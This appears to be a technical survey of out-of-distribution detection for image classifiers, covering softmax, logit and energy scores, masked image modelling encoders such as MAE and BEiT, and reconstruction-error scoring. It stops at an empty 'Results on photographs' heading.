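# Detecting out-of-distribution images with masked image modelling and other self-supervised features

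## The detection problem and the confidence-based baselines

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. For an image classifier, in-distribution (ID) images come from the same kind of data and the same classes as a reference training set. An OOD image comes from elsewhere, usually because it shows a class that the training set lacks. The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Others use features, the numbers a network computes to represent an image. Many recent ones take these features from networks trained without labels, for example by masked image modelling, which trains a network to predict hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Researchers usually compare new detectors with the confidence-based scores, which need only the classifier.

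### An answer for every input

A classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers for each image, called logits and written here as $f_1, \dots, f_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to one over the K training classes, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. It can never predict "none of these" because that option has no logit. CIFAR-10, for example, is a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on it divides all of its probability among those ten classes even when the photograph shows an apple.

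*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to the closed-world assumption that test images come from the same distribution as the training images. It gives the example of a food classifier that assigns selfies to a food category. In an example from *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a model may confidently classify a photograph of a crab as "clapping", although nothing related to crabs appeared in training.

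A detector computes one number for each image, the OOD score S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) is below λ, the system accepts the image and uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise it rejects the image, which in practice may mean passing it to a person. In this report, a higher score always means the image is more likely to be OOD, though many papers use the opposite sign.

The threshold λ is set using held-out ID images. For example, a developer with 1,000 held-out images of the known classes can compute their scores and place λ so that 950 fall below it. This requires no OOD images, which matters because nobody can collect a fair sample of everything unfamiliar in advance. The system will then reject about 5% of ID images, provided that those in deployment resemble the held-out ones. The procedure does not guarantee how many OOD images the system will catch.

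### New classes and new appearances

*Distribution shift* covers at least two things, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as separate axes. In semantic shift, new categories appear, such as a bicycle when the system has no class for bicycles. In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but other properties of the images change, as when the system is used at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses the night-time example, in which a model trained on daytime images is given images with different contrast and brightness.

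The axes are harder to separate in data than in theory. Yang and colleagues note that a change in the distribution of labels also changes the distribution of images. A score may therefore flag a new class only because its images look different from the training images. Such a score would also flag known classes photographed in unfamiliar lighting.

Most of the field thinks a detector should accept altered images of known classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of detection methods, count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, since a dog classifier ought to recognise it anyway. They also ran a harder test in which the detector has to accept both ordinary and altered ID images, and every current approach struggled with it. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical image classification, where a hospital may want a model that refuses anything unlike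 its training data, whatever the class. The choice depends on how far one trusts the classifier under the changed conditions. Here OOD will usually mean a new class.

Near-OOD images, which closely resemble the ID data, are harder to tell apart from it than far-OOD images, which plainly differ. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 (a related dataset with 100 other object classes) in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group.

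Benchmarks divide near-OOD from far-OOD sets in different ways. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets have semantic shift only, while far-OOD sets add an obvious covariate shift. The later version could not sort by meaning for ImageNet-1K, a dataset of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 very varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This is a sensible way to get an easy and a hard test, but it means that near-OOD sets are harder on ImageNet by construction. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead measured distances between datasets with CLIP, a network that places images and text in one feature space, and formed near, mid and far groups. In their grouping, the house-number dataset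 SVHN is mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for TinyImageNet, because the label depends on which in-distribution dataset it is paired with.

### AUROC and FPR95

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the area is the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a random ID image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

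Suppose four OOD images have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four ID images have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. They form 16 OOD-ID pairs. The OOD image at 0.9 outscores all four ID images, those at 0.7 and 0.6 outscore three each, and the one at 0.3 outscores two. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only four ID images, the nearest equivalent is to accept all four, which puts the threshold just above 0.8. Three of the four OOD images are then accepted, a rate of 75% (which equals the AUROC only by coincidence). If the ID image at 0.8 had scored 0.5 instead, the AUROC would rise to 14 of 16, or 87.5%, and the share of OOD images accepted would fall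 from 75% to 25%. A few ID images with high scores can therefore raise FPR95 considerably.

A "false positive" here is an OOD image accepted as ID, as in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. The two FPR@95 figures are not comparable. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

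Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD images are, though this matters to users. Suppose 1 input in 100 is OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 33%. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID images and 67 of the 100 OOD images, so only about 12% of the images it rejects are OOD. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the proportion of OOD images. Both AUROC and FPR95 also depend on which images are in the test set, and some widely used test sets have faults.

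### Softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the plainest score of all, the maximum softmax probability. With the sign turned so that higher means more likely OOD, it is

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, dropped the softmax step and used the largest logit directly:

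$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k$$

Liu and colleagues combined all the logits into one quantity, the energy:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

Their general formula divides the logits by a temperature T, but they found that larger values of T made ID and OOD images harder to separate, so they recommend T = 1, as written here. Without its minus sign, the energy is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K. When one class dominates, the two are almost equal.

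Three made-up sets of logits show where the scores part.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | 10 | 10.02 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.500 | 10 | 10.69 |

The first two rows have the same softmax confidence because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Liu and colleagues write the logarithm of the softmax confidence as the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp. Both terms tend to be larger for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the information that could separate ID from OOD images. They illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, respectively, while the log-sum-exp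 values were 11.19 and 7.11.

In the third row, two classes tie with high logits, so softmax confidence drops to a half, which wrongly suggests an unfamiliar image. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this happens often on large datasets, where many classes look alike and an ordinary ID image gets low confidence because its exact class is hard to determine. Their measurements fit this explanation. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the average AUROCs were nearly equal, at 90.08% for softmax confidence and 90.22% for maximum logit. With Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes, the averages were 76.0% and 85.8%. For an ImageNet classifier tested against images of textures, softmax confidence reached 80% and maximum logit 87%.

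Energy also improved on softmax confidence on average, but not on every test set by both measures. Using a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD test sets, Liu and colleagues report that average FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. On textures, AUROC fell by more than three points. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, energy did better on average by both measures, but it still accepted 73.6% of OOD images at the 95% threshold.

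Liu and colleagues also argue from theory that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of ID images. This argument seems weaker than the measurements, which are the main support for the score. Adding a constant to all the logits of one image changes its energy by that amount but does not change its softmax probabilities, and hence does not change the usual training loss. Ordinary training therefore does not determine the absolute level of the energy.

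### High confidence on unfamiliar images

Classifiers can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs partly because softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns modest differences between them into near-certainty. In a three-class problem, a logit four units higher than each of the other two gives a confidence of about 0.96. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

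The logits can differ that much because training only teaches the network to separate the known classes from each other. Wang and colleagues describe each logit as the inner product, after a shift of origin, of the image's features with a vector for that class. An unfamiliar image whose features lie largely along the "truck" vector therefore gets a large truck logit. Any component of the features at right angles to all the class vectors, however unusual, has no effect on the logits.

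*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a more extreme version. ReLU networks, a very common type, pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, which makes the logits piecewise linear functions of the input. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number α, it eventually enters one linear piece and stays there, because there are only finitely many pieces. Every logit then changes linearly with α. Unless two logits tie for the greatest slope, the one with the greatest slope exceeds the rest by a margin that grows without limit, and softmax confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method working on the classifier's output can identify such inputs as OOD. Energy and maximum logit also fail when the winning logit is itself rising, since both then score the input as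 increasingly familiar.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to real images, whose pixel values are bounded. They scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was almost certain of its answer, then clipped it back into the valid pixel range. The classifier still gave 99.9% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%. The effect is milder on natural photographs. The same kind of classifier had an average confidence of 0.80 on SVHN, compared with 0.95 on its own test images.

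The baseline still works because of that gap. A confidence of 0.80 on house numbers makes no sense as a probability of being right, but it is lower than 0.95, and detection depends only on how the scores are ordered. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, confidence averaged 91%, but the AUROC was still 90%.

### Why these scores remain the standard comparison

Confidence-based scores add almost no computation, because the classifier already computes its logits and each score is one short calculation over those K numbers. They need no second network, further training or store of training features to search, and they leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. Yang and colleagues observe that the cost of retraining can be prohibitive for a system in production. Methods that require more than these baselines therefore need to be justified by better detection.

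Confidence-based baselines have also proved hard to beat on every dataset. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming the task and calls their baseline "nontrivial to surpass", five years after it appeared. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K and found that none performed best on every dataset. Softmax confidence also tends to be low when the classifier is wrong about an ID image, so it can help detect those errors too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability-based scores were still the best at catching them.

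In their results, the best score for detecting OOD images depended on the network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images got further from the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, most of the leading scores measured how badly a simplified model of the training features reconstructs the new image's features.

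## How masked image modelling trains an encoder

Feature-based scores depend on the encoder, the network that computes the features. A classifier's encoder learns from labels. Masked image modelling (MIM) hides patches of each image and takes the training targets from those patches, so the images need no labels.

### The vision transformer

MIM methods mostly use a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch contains 768 numbers. A linear layer maps these numbers to a vector called a token, and the network adds a position embedding to the token, which is a vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid.

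The tokens then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. In each block, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Self-attention allows the token for a patch of fur to include information about an ear elsewhere in the image. The base-size model, ViT-Base, has 12 blocks and about 86 million parameters.

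Many versions add a class token, which does not correspond to any patch but can gather information from all of them. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) keep this name in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, although they attach no label to the token in training. The features of the whole image are usually either the final class token or the average of the final patch tokens.

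### Predicting pixels with a masked autoencoder

The masked autoencoder (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, predicts the pixels of the hidden patches. For one image, a training step goes as follows:

1. Cut the image into 196 patches and choose 147 of them (75%) at random to hide.
2. Pass the other 49 through the encoder, whose input omits the hidden patches altogether.
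3. Return the 49 encoded tokens to their places in the grid and fill the 147 gaps with copies of a mask token, a single learned vector that stands for a missing patch. Add position embeddings, without which the copies would all be identical.
4. Pass all 196 tokens through the decoder, a smaller transformer that outputs 768 pixel values for each patch.
5. Compare the output with the true pixels of the 147 hidden patches, and adjust both networks to reduce the error.

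The loss is the mean squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{768} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ holds the true pixel values of patch i and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones. He and colleagues leave the visible patches out of the sum only because including them lowered accuracy by about half a point. They got better features by rescaling the target pixels of each patch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. After training they discard the decoder, and the encoder processes all 196 patches of an ordinary image.

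The high masking ratio is meant to make the task hard. Neighbouring patches are so alike that a network can often fill a single gap by extending the lines and textures around it. Hiding three quarters of the image removes most of those neighbours. He and colleagues measured the effect with a linear probe, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its features. With ViT-Large, a bigger version of the network, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as they increased the masking ratio to 75%.

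Keeping mask tokens out of the encoder also helped. When the encoder received them, probe accuracy was only 59.6% and training took 3.3 times as much computation. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that accuracy suffers because the encoder trains on input full of mask tokens but later processes images that contain none.

### Predicting codes with BEiT

In *BEiT*, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) had earlier trained an encoder to predict a code for each masked patch instead of its pixels. They argued that a network trained to predict pixels uses its capacity on short-range dependencies and fine detail. They wanted the encoder to choose from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model does when it predicts a missing word. BEiT therefore uses a second network, a tokenizer, to turn each image into a 14 by 14 grid of codes from a vocabulary of 8,192. They used the existing tokenizer from the image generator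 DALL-E.

BEiT hides about 40% of the patches, at most 75 of the 196, in rectangular blocks of at least 16 patches where possible. It replaces each hidden patch with a learned mask vector, so its encoder processes all 196 positions. For each hidden position, a softmax layer then assigns a probability to every code in the vocabulary. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{BEiT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(z_i \mid x^{M})$$

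where $z_i$ is the tokenizer's code for patch i and $x^{M}$ is the image with the patches in M replaced. A network that guessed uniformly would incur a loss of log 8,192, or about 9.0, for each hidden patch. One that gave the right code a probability of one half would incur 0.69.

The two groups disagree about whether codes are necessary. When Bao and colleagues replaced the codes with pixels as BEiT's prediction targets, accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning (further training, here on labelled images) fell from 82.9% to 81.0%. He and colleagues tried both targets in MAE and got 83.6% with either, as long as they rescaled the pixels. Both results can be right, because MAE also differs from BEiT in its masking ratio and decoder. Together, the results suggest that pixel targets do not reduce fine-tuned accuracy if the rest of the design suits them.

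*BEiT v2* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2022) kept the 40% masking ratio and the 8,192 codes but trained a new tokenizer. A decoder has to reconstruct the image's CLIP features, rather than its pixels, from the tokenizer's codes. The resulting codes depend more on a patch's content than on its colour or lighting. One code covers the eyes of people, cats, dogs, fish and snakes, although the tokenizer also wrongly assigned it to a spot on a fish's body. Because CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text, the targets in BEiT v2 carry information from human descriptions, even though the masked training itself uses no labels.

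BEiT v2 has a second loss to train the class token, since the first applies only to individual patches. A shallow decoder receives the final class token together with patch tokens from an earlier layer (the ninth of 12 in ViT-Base) and predicts the same hidden codes. The earlier patch tokens have had less processing, so the decoder does better if the class token carries information about the whole image. Peng and colleagues add this loss to the first and discard the shallow decoder after training. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.1%.

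### Contrastive learning and self-distillation

Other self-supervised methods compare whole views of an image and reconstruct nothing. In contrastive learning, the encoder learns to give two views of the same image similar vectors and views of different images dissimilar ones. MoCo v3, the version that Chen, Xie and He (2021) present in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, takes two randomly altered crops of each image. One encoder maps the first crop to a vector q, and a second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first one's, maps the other crop to $k^+$. Crops of the other images in the batch give the vectors $k^-$. The loss is

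$$L_{\text{MoCo}} = -\log \frac{e^{q \cdot k^+/\tau}}{e^{q \cdot k^+/\tau} + \sum_{k^-} e^{q \cdot k^-/\tau}}$$

with a temperature τ of 0.2. This is a classifier's softmax loss in which the correct "class" is the other crop of the same image. If q has a similarity of 0.9 to its match and 0.1 to each of three other images, the match gets a probability of 0.95. In practice a batch of 4,096 images supplies 4,095 alternatives.

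DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, needs no comparison with other images. A student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a fixed set of values that stand for no named classes. For two different crops x and x′ of an image, the loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution $P_t$ and the student's distribution $P_s$:

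$$L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{k} P_t(x)_k \log P_s(x')_k$$

The teacher receives only large crops, which cover most of the image. The student also receives small crops and is trained to predict the teacher's output from them. The two networks could match perfectly by giving every image the same output. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues subtract a running average from the teacher's outputs so that no single value dominates, and sharpen the teacher's output distribution so that it doesn't become uniform.

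DINO's successor belongs to both families. *DINOv2* (2023) combines the DINO loss with one from a method called iBOT, which hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher. The student has to match the teacher's output at each hidden position:

$$L_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} p_{t,i} \log p_{s,i}$$

This loss is the same as BEiT's, except that the target is the teacher's probabilities instead of a fixed code. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) describes the idea as "similar in spirit to masked autoencoding". According to *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), adding this masked loss to DINO improved nearest-neighbour classification, segmentation and object detection at all four model sizes after 300 epochs (passes through the training data). Comparing DINOv2 with BEiT therefore means comparing two masked methods with different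 targets, and DINOv2 also has a whole-image loss.

The encoders differ most when their features are used without fine-tuning. The table lists the ImageNet-1K accuracies that Bao, He, Chen, Caron, Peng and their colleagues reported for ViT-Base. Training lengths differ, so small gaps in accuracy mean little.

| Encoder | What it learns to predict or match | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
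| BEiT | DALL-E codes of hidden patches | 56.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE | Pixels of hidden patches | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| MoCo v3 | Another crop, against other images | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| DINO | A teacher's output for another crop | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| BEiT v2 | CLIP-based codes of hidden patches | 80.1% | 85.0% |

Bao and colleagues say that BEiT has a low probe result because, unlike MoCo v3 and DINO, it does not train a vector for the whole image. Fine-tuning removes the gap. Kaiming He and colleagues found that retraining only the last block of a ViT-Large MAE raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, so the encoder already held much of the information about classes in a form that a linear classifier could not use. BEiT v2 is the only one of the masked encoders without a low probe result. It reached 77.9% even without the extra loss for the class token, so most of its advantage over BEiT probably comes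 from the CLIP-based codes.

### The shortcut argument

*Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the main argument for using MIM in OOD detection, and *MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a fox. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs to learn only some pattern that separates them. If only the cats in the training set have pointed ears, the network can rely on the ears, and it then classifies a fox, which also has pointed ears, as a cat. Li and colleagues extend the objection to contrastive learning, which they regard as classification with artificial labels.

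Reconstruction is supposed to prevent this shortcut. The mask sometimes covers the ears, so the network cannot rely on them, and it also has to predict fur, legs and background. Li and colleagues conclude that MIM forces the network to learn the real distribution of the ID images, and that this moves OOD images further from the ID images.

The claim about classifiers is plausible, because their training loss does not reward representing how a cat differs from a fox when the training data contains no foxes. Li and colleagues support the claim with research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a secret trigger to training images that keep their correct labels, and the trained model later misclassifies any image with the trigger. Such attacks show that a classifier can come to depend on a small planted pattern, but not that classifiers learn only such patterns. They also provide no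 evidence about how a masked model would perform.

Caron and colleagues found that DINO's attention maps trace the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) gives the overlap between such maps and hand-drawn object masks as 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for a ViT trained with labels. This fits the idea that training on labels narrows what a network represents. But DINO reconstructs nothing, so reconstruction cannot be the only way to avoid this narrowing.

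### Limits of the argument

The argument assumes that the masked loss teaches the network about the ID images. In the 2023 method, Li and colleagues apply that loss to ImageNet-21k, a general collection with far more classes than the ID sets. They use the ID set only afterwards, when they fine-tune the network on its labels. The masked stage can therefore teach the network what photographs look like in general, but it can't teach the network to treat only CIFAR-10, say, as familiar. ImageNet's classes include foxes, so the encoder may well have been trained to fill in missing parts of fox images. The last stage of training is also classification, which, according to the argument, causes shortcuts. The published procedure shows this mismatch, but its effect on the fox example is an inference. The better detection results that Li and colleagues report for masked pretraining may have other causes.

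A second gap is mathematical, and the point here is analysis of the losses rather than a finding from the papers. One can write the probability of an image as

$$p(x) = p(x_{\text{visible}}) \, p(x_{\text{hidden}} \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

A masked loss measures how well a network predicts the hidden patches from the visible ones, but not how probable the visible patches are. In their theoretical account of BEiT, for example, Bao and colleagues bound the probability of the original image given its masked version. A network may predict the hidden half of a brick wall very well from the visible half even if brick walls are rare in the training data. In principle, one could estimate the probability of a whole image by starting with an empty grid, predicting the patches one after another and multiplying their probabilities. This would require predictions from grids ranging from empty to nearly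 complete, but MAE and BEiT each train at a roughly fixed masking ratio.

Even the second factor is only approximate, because BEiT predicts each hidden patch separately. Suppose two hidden patches belong to a car that is equally likely to be entirely red or entirely blue. The best separate predictions give each patch a probability of one half for each colour. Multiplying them gives a probability of one quarter that the first patch is red and the second is blue, which never occurs. MAE has a related problem. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the possible answers, here a purple patch that matches neither car.

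Reconstruction doesn't necessarily require a model of the whole image, because a network can fill in some masked patches by copying from nearby ones. Random masking makes this shortcut harder but doesn't remove it. He and colleagues do say that heavy masking calls for "holistic understanding", and their networks fill large gaps with plausible objects, but they offer the link between this behaviour and useful features as a hypothesis. Better reconstruction doesn't always mean better features. When they kept one patch in every four on a regular grid, the reconstructions were sharper and the training loss was lower than with random masking at the same ratio, but linear-probe accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 73.5% for random masking.

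The loss also gives no special weight to the details that define a class. If a cat's ears fill 2 of the 196 patches, and errors are equal across patches, the ears contribute about 1% of the loss on average. Grass, sky and fur contribute most of the rest. An encoder can therefore greatly reduce its loss by learning textures and lighting, even if its features barely separate a cat from a fox. This is an inference from the form of the loss, but the low linear-probe results for BEiT and MAE are consistent with it. As a result, any score that measures distances between features may respond more to an unusual background than to an unfamiliar animal.

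## Scoring an image by its reconstruction error

A masked network can score an image without a classifier or feature comparison. The detector hides part of the image, the network fills it in, and the reconstruction error is the OOD score. A network trained only on ID images should fill gaps well in similar images and badly in unfamiliar ones. *MOODv2* illustrates this idea with reconstructed images but uses a different score.

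### The procedure

With a masked autoencoder, the steps are as follows:

1. Train the encoder and decoder on ID images, or take a pretrained pair and continue training them on ID images. Keep the decoder, which He and colleagues discard.
2. Draw K random masks for the test image.
3. Under each mask, reconstruct the hidden patches and measure the error of each one.
4. Average the errors over the hidden patches and then over the masks.
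5. Reject the image if the average is above a threshold, set beforehand by scoring held-out ID images in the same way.

The score is

$$S_{\text{rec}}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|M_k|} \sum_{i \in M_k} d\left(x_i, \hat{x}_i^{(k)}\right)$$

where $M_k$ is the set of patches hidden by mask k, $\hat{x}_i^{(k)}$ is the reconstruction of patch i under that mask, and d measures the error. If d is the mean squared difference between pixels, this is MAE's training loss computed on a test image and averaged over several masks.

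The held-out images must not come from the network's training set. A network usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on training images would be too low and would reject too many ordinary images. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) took a similar precaution in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*. They used the face dataset CelebA-HQ as ID test data, but the available model for it had been trained on the whole dataset, so they chose a model trained on a different set of faces.

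### Masking ratio and number of masks

ID and OOD images both get small errors if the mask hides very little, because the network can copy from neighbouring patches, and both get large errors if the mask hides almost everything. Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues point out that the reconstruction of a fully masked image does not depend on the image. They hide half of each image with an 8 by 8 checkerboard mask. Kaiming He and colleagues chose MAE's ratio of 75% because it gave good features, so it may not be the best ratio for scoring.

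In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) varied the masking ratio on spectrograms, which are images of the frequencies in a sound over time. They trained an autoencoder on recordings of a wood planer running normally and tested it on recordings that included faults such as stuck boards. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, masking 30% gave the best AUROC, 90.2%, compared with 86.4% for masking 75%. With patches of 16 by 16, masking 90% was best at 80.8%, and masking 30% gave only 63.6%. The best ratio seems to depend on the patch size.

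These figures are rough because the AUROC varied by several points between training runs. Elrashid and colleagues masked the spectrograms only during training. Over five runs, the masked autoencoder had an average AUROC of 86.4%, compared with 88.5% for an ordinary autoencoder that learned to copy whole spectrograms. Masking did not improve detection here, but it made the error maps match the experts' annotations better.

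The number of masks affects how much of the image is scored. At a ratio of 75%, each mask leaves a quarter of the patches visible, and visible patches aren't scored. After K random masks, a given patch has a $0.25^K$ chance of never having been hidden. Two masks miss about 12 of the 196 patches on average, and four miss fewer than one. Two complementary checkerboard masks hide every patch exactly once.

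Using more masks makes the score less random. If the errors under different masks were independent, averaging 32 of them would divide the standard deviation by about 5.7. The performance of *MAEDAY*, a detector of manufacturing defects (Schwartz, Arbelle and colleagues, 2022), levelled off at about 32 masks. Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues use ten and take the median, because the occasional reconstruction is unusually good or bad by chance.

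### Pixels or codes

Pixel error penalises any reconstruction that differs from the original, even a plausible one. In the earlier car example, the purple prediction gives a large error whether the familiar car is red or blue. Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues instead use LPIPS, which measures how different two images look using a pretrained network.

With codes, the error of a hidden patch is its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct code. If red and blue each have a probability of about one half, the surprisal is 0.69 for either. A green car with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. The score can therefore distinguish an uncertain choice between familiar options from an option to which the network gave a low probability.

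In *MIM-OOD*, Naval Marimont, Siomos and Tarroni (2023) trained their models on brain MRI scans of 1,013 healthy young adults and looked for tumours in scans from another dataset. A tokenizer turned each slice of 160 by 160 pixels into a 20 by 20 grid of codes from a vocabulary of 256. They scored each code by the probability the masked model assigned to it, which separated tumour areas from the rest with an AUROC of 82.7%.

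Naval Marimont and colleagues did better with a second network, which they trained to spot randomly replaced codes. It reached 85.9% and raised average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, from 0.084 to 0.186. They attribute the simple score's weakness to predicting each hidden code separately, which ignores how the codes fit together.

The full method replaces the suspicious codes with samples from the masked model, turns the result back into an image and marks the pixels that changed. At the best threshold for each method, the marked areas overlapped the true tumours with a Dice score of 0.458, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that predicted the codes one at a time in a fixed order scored 0.301. These results are for locating abnormal regions within a scan, so they do not show how well the method would rank whole images.

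### Cost per image

A reconstruction score needs a pass for every mask, whereas a confidence-based score needs only the classifier's single pass. With 32 masks, MAE's encoder processes 32 × 49 = 1,568 visible tokens, as many as in eight unmasked images, but its decoder processes all 196 positions 32 times.

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Using one to fill a gap requires running all the steps, and Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues do this ten times per image. Naval Marimont and colleagues report 9.5 seconds for 32 slices on one graphics card, compared with 244 seconds for the sequential model. Going from four restorations per slice to eight doubled the time but raised the Dice score only from 0.458 to 0.461.

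### Masked diffusion

Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, give a complete recipe for a masked score, which they call MaskDiff-AD. A masked diffusion model learns to recover hidden values at masking ratios from almost zero to one. It works on discrete values, such as the entries in a table or the tokens of a text. To score a sample x, the method hides each entry independently with probability τ and computes the average surprisal over the set M of hidden entries:

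$$s(x, M) = -\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{j \in M} \log p(x_j \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

Here s is BEiT's loss divided by the number of hidden positions. The final score averages s over nine values of τ, from 0.1 to 0.9, using 16 masked copies of each table or 24 of each text at each value. A table therefore needs 144 predictions and a text needs 216, but neither needs step-by-step generation.

Lixing Zhang and colleagues average over several masking ratios because the best single ratio differed between datasets. On a table of vehicle claims, the AUROC rose and then fell as they hid more entries. They suggest that a low ratio hides too little to expose broken dependencies, while a high ratio makes normal samples hard to reconstruct as well.

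Artificial strings of 40 binary digits illustrate the score. Each string starts with a coin toss, which every digit copies with an 8% chance of error. In an anomalous string, one chosen digit is usually the opposite of the toss. That digit is still 0 or 1 equally often, so only its disagreement with the others is unusual. If the visible digits reveal the toss, the expected surprisal is 0.28 nats for a normal digit and 2.33 nats for the altered one.

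Averaging the errors can hide a small anomaly. In the same example, the altered digit raises the expected average over all 40 digits only from 0.28 to 0.33, while the averages of normal strings vary with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Using the largest error instead avoids this problem, but then a single odd patch can make the detector reject an ordinary image.

Lixing Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tables and four collections of text, but on no images. On the tables, its average rank of 3.9 was the best of the 14 methods compared. Its AUROC was 97.6% on email spam, the highest of any method, but 58.8% on Yelp reviews, where a detector based on pretrained text features reached 94.5%. The researchers suggest that longer texts, or texts richer in meaning, may need a more specialised network.

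BEiT's codes are discrete, so the formula would apply to them directly. But BEiT was trained with about 40% of the patches hidden, and its predictions may be poor when 10% or 90% are hidden. Using the full range of masking ratios on images would probably require a new model.

### Results on photographs

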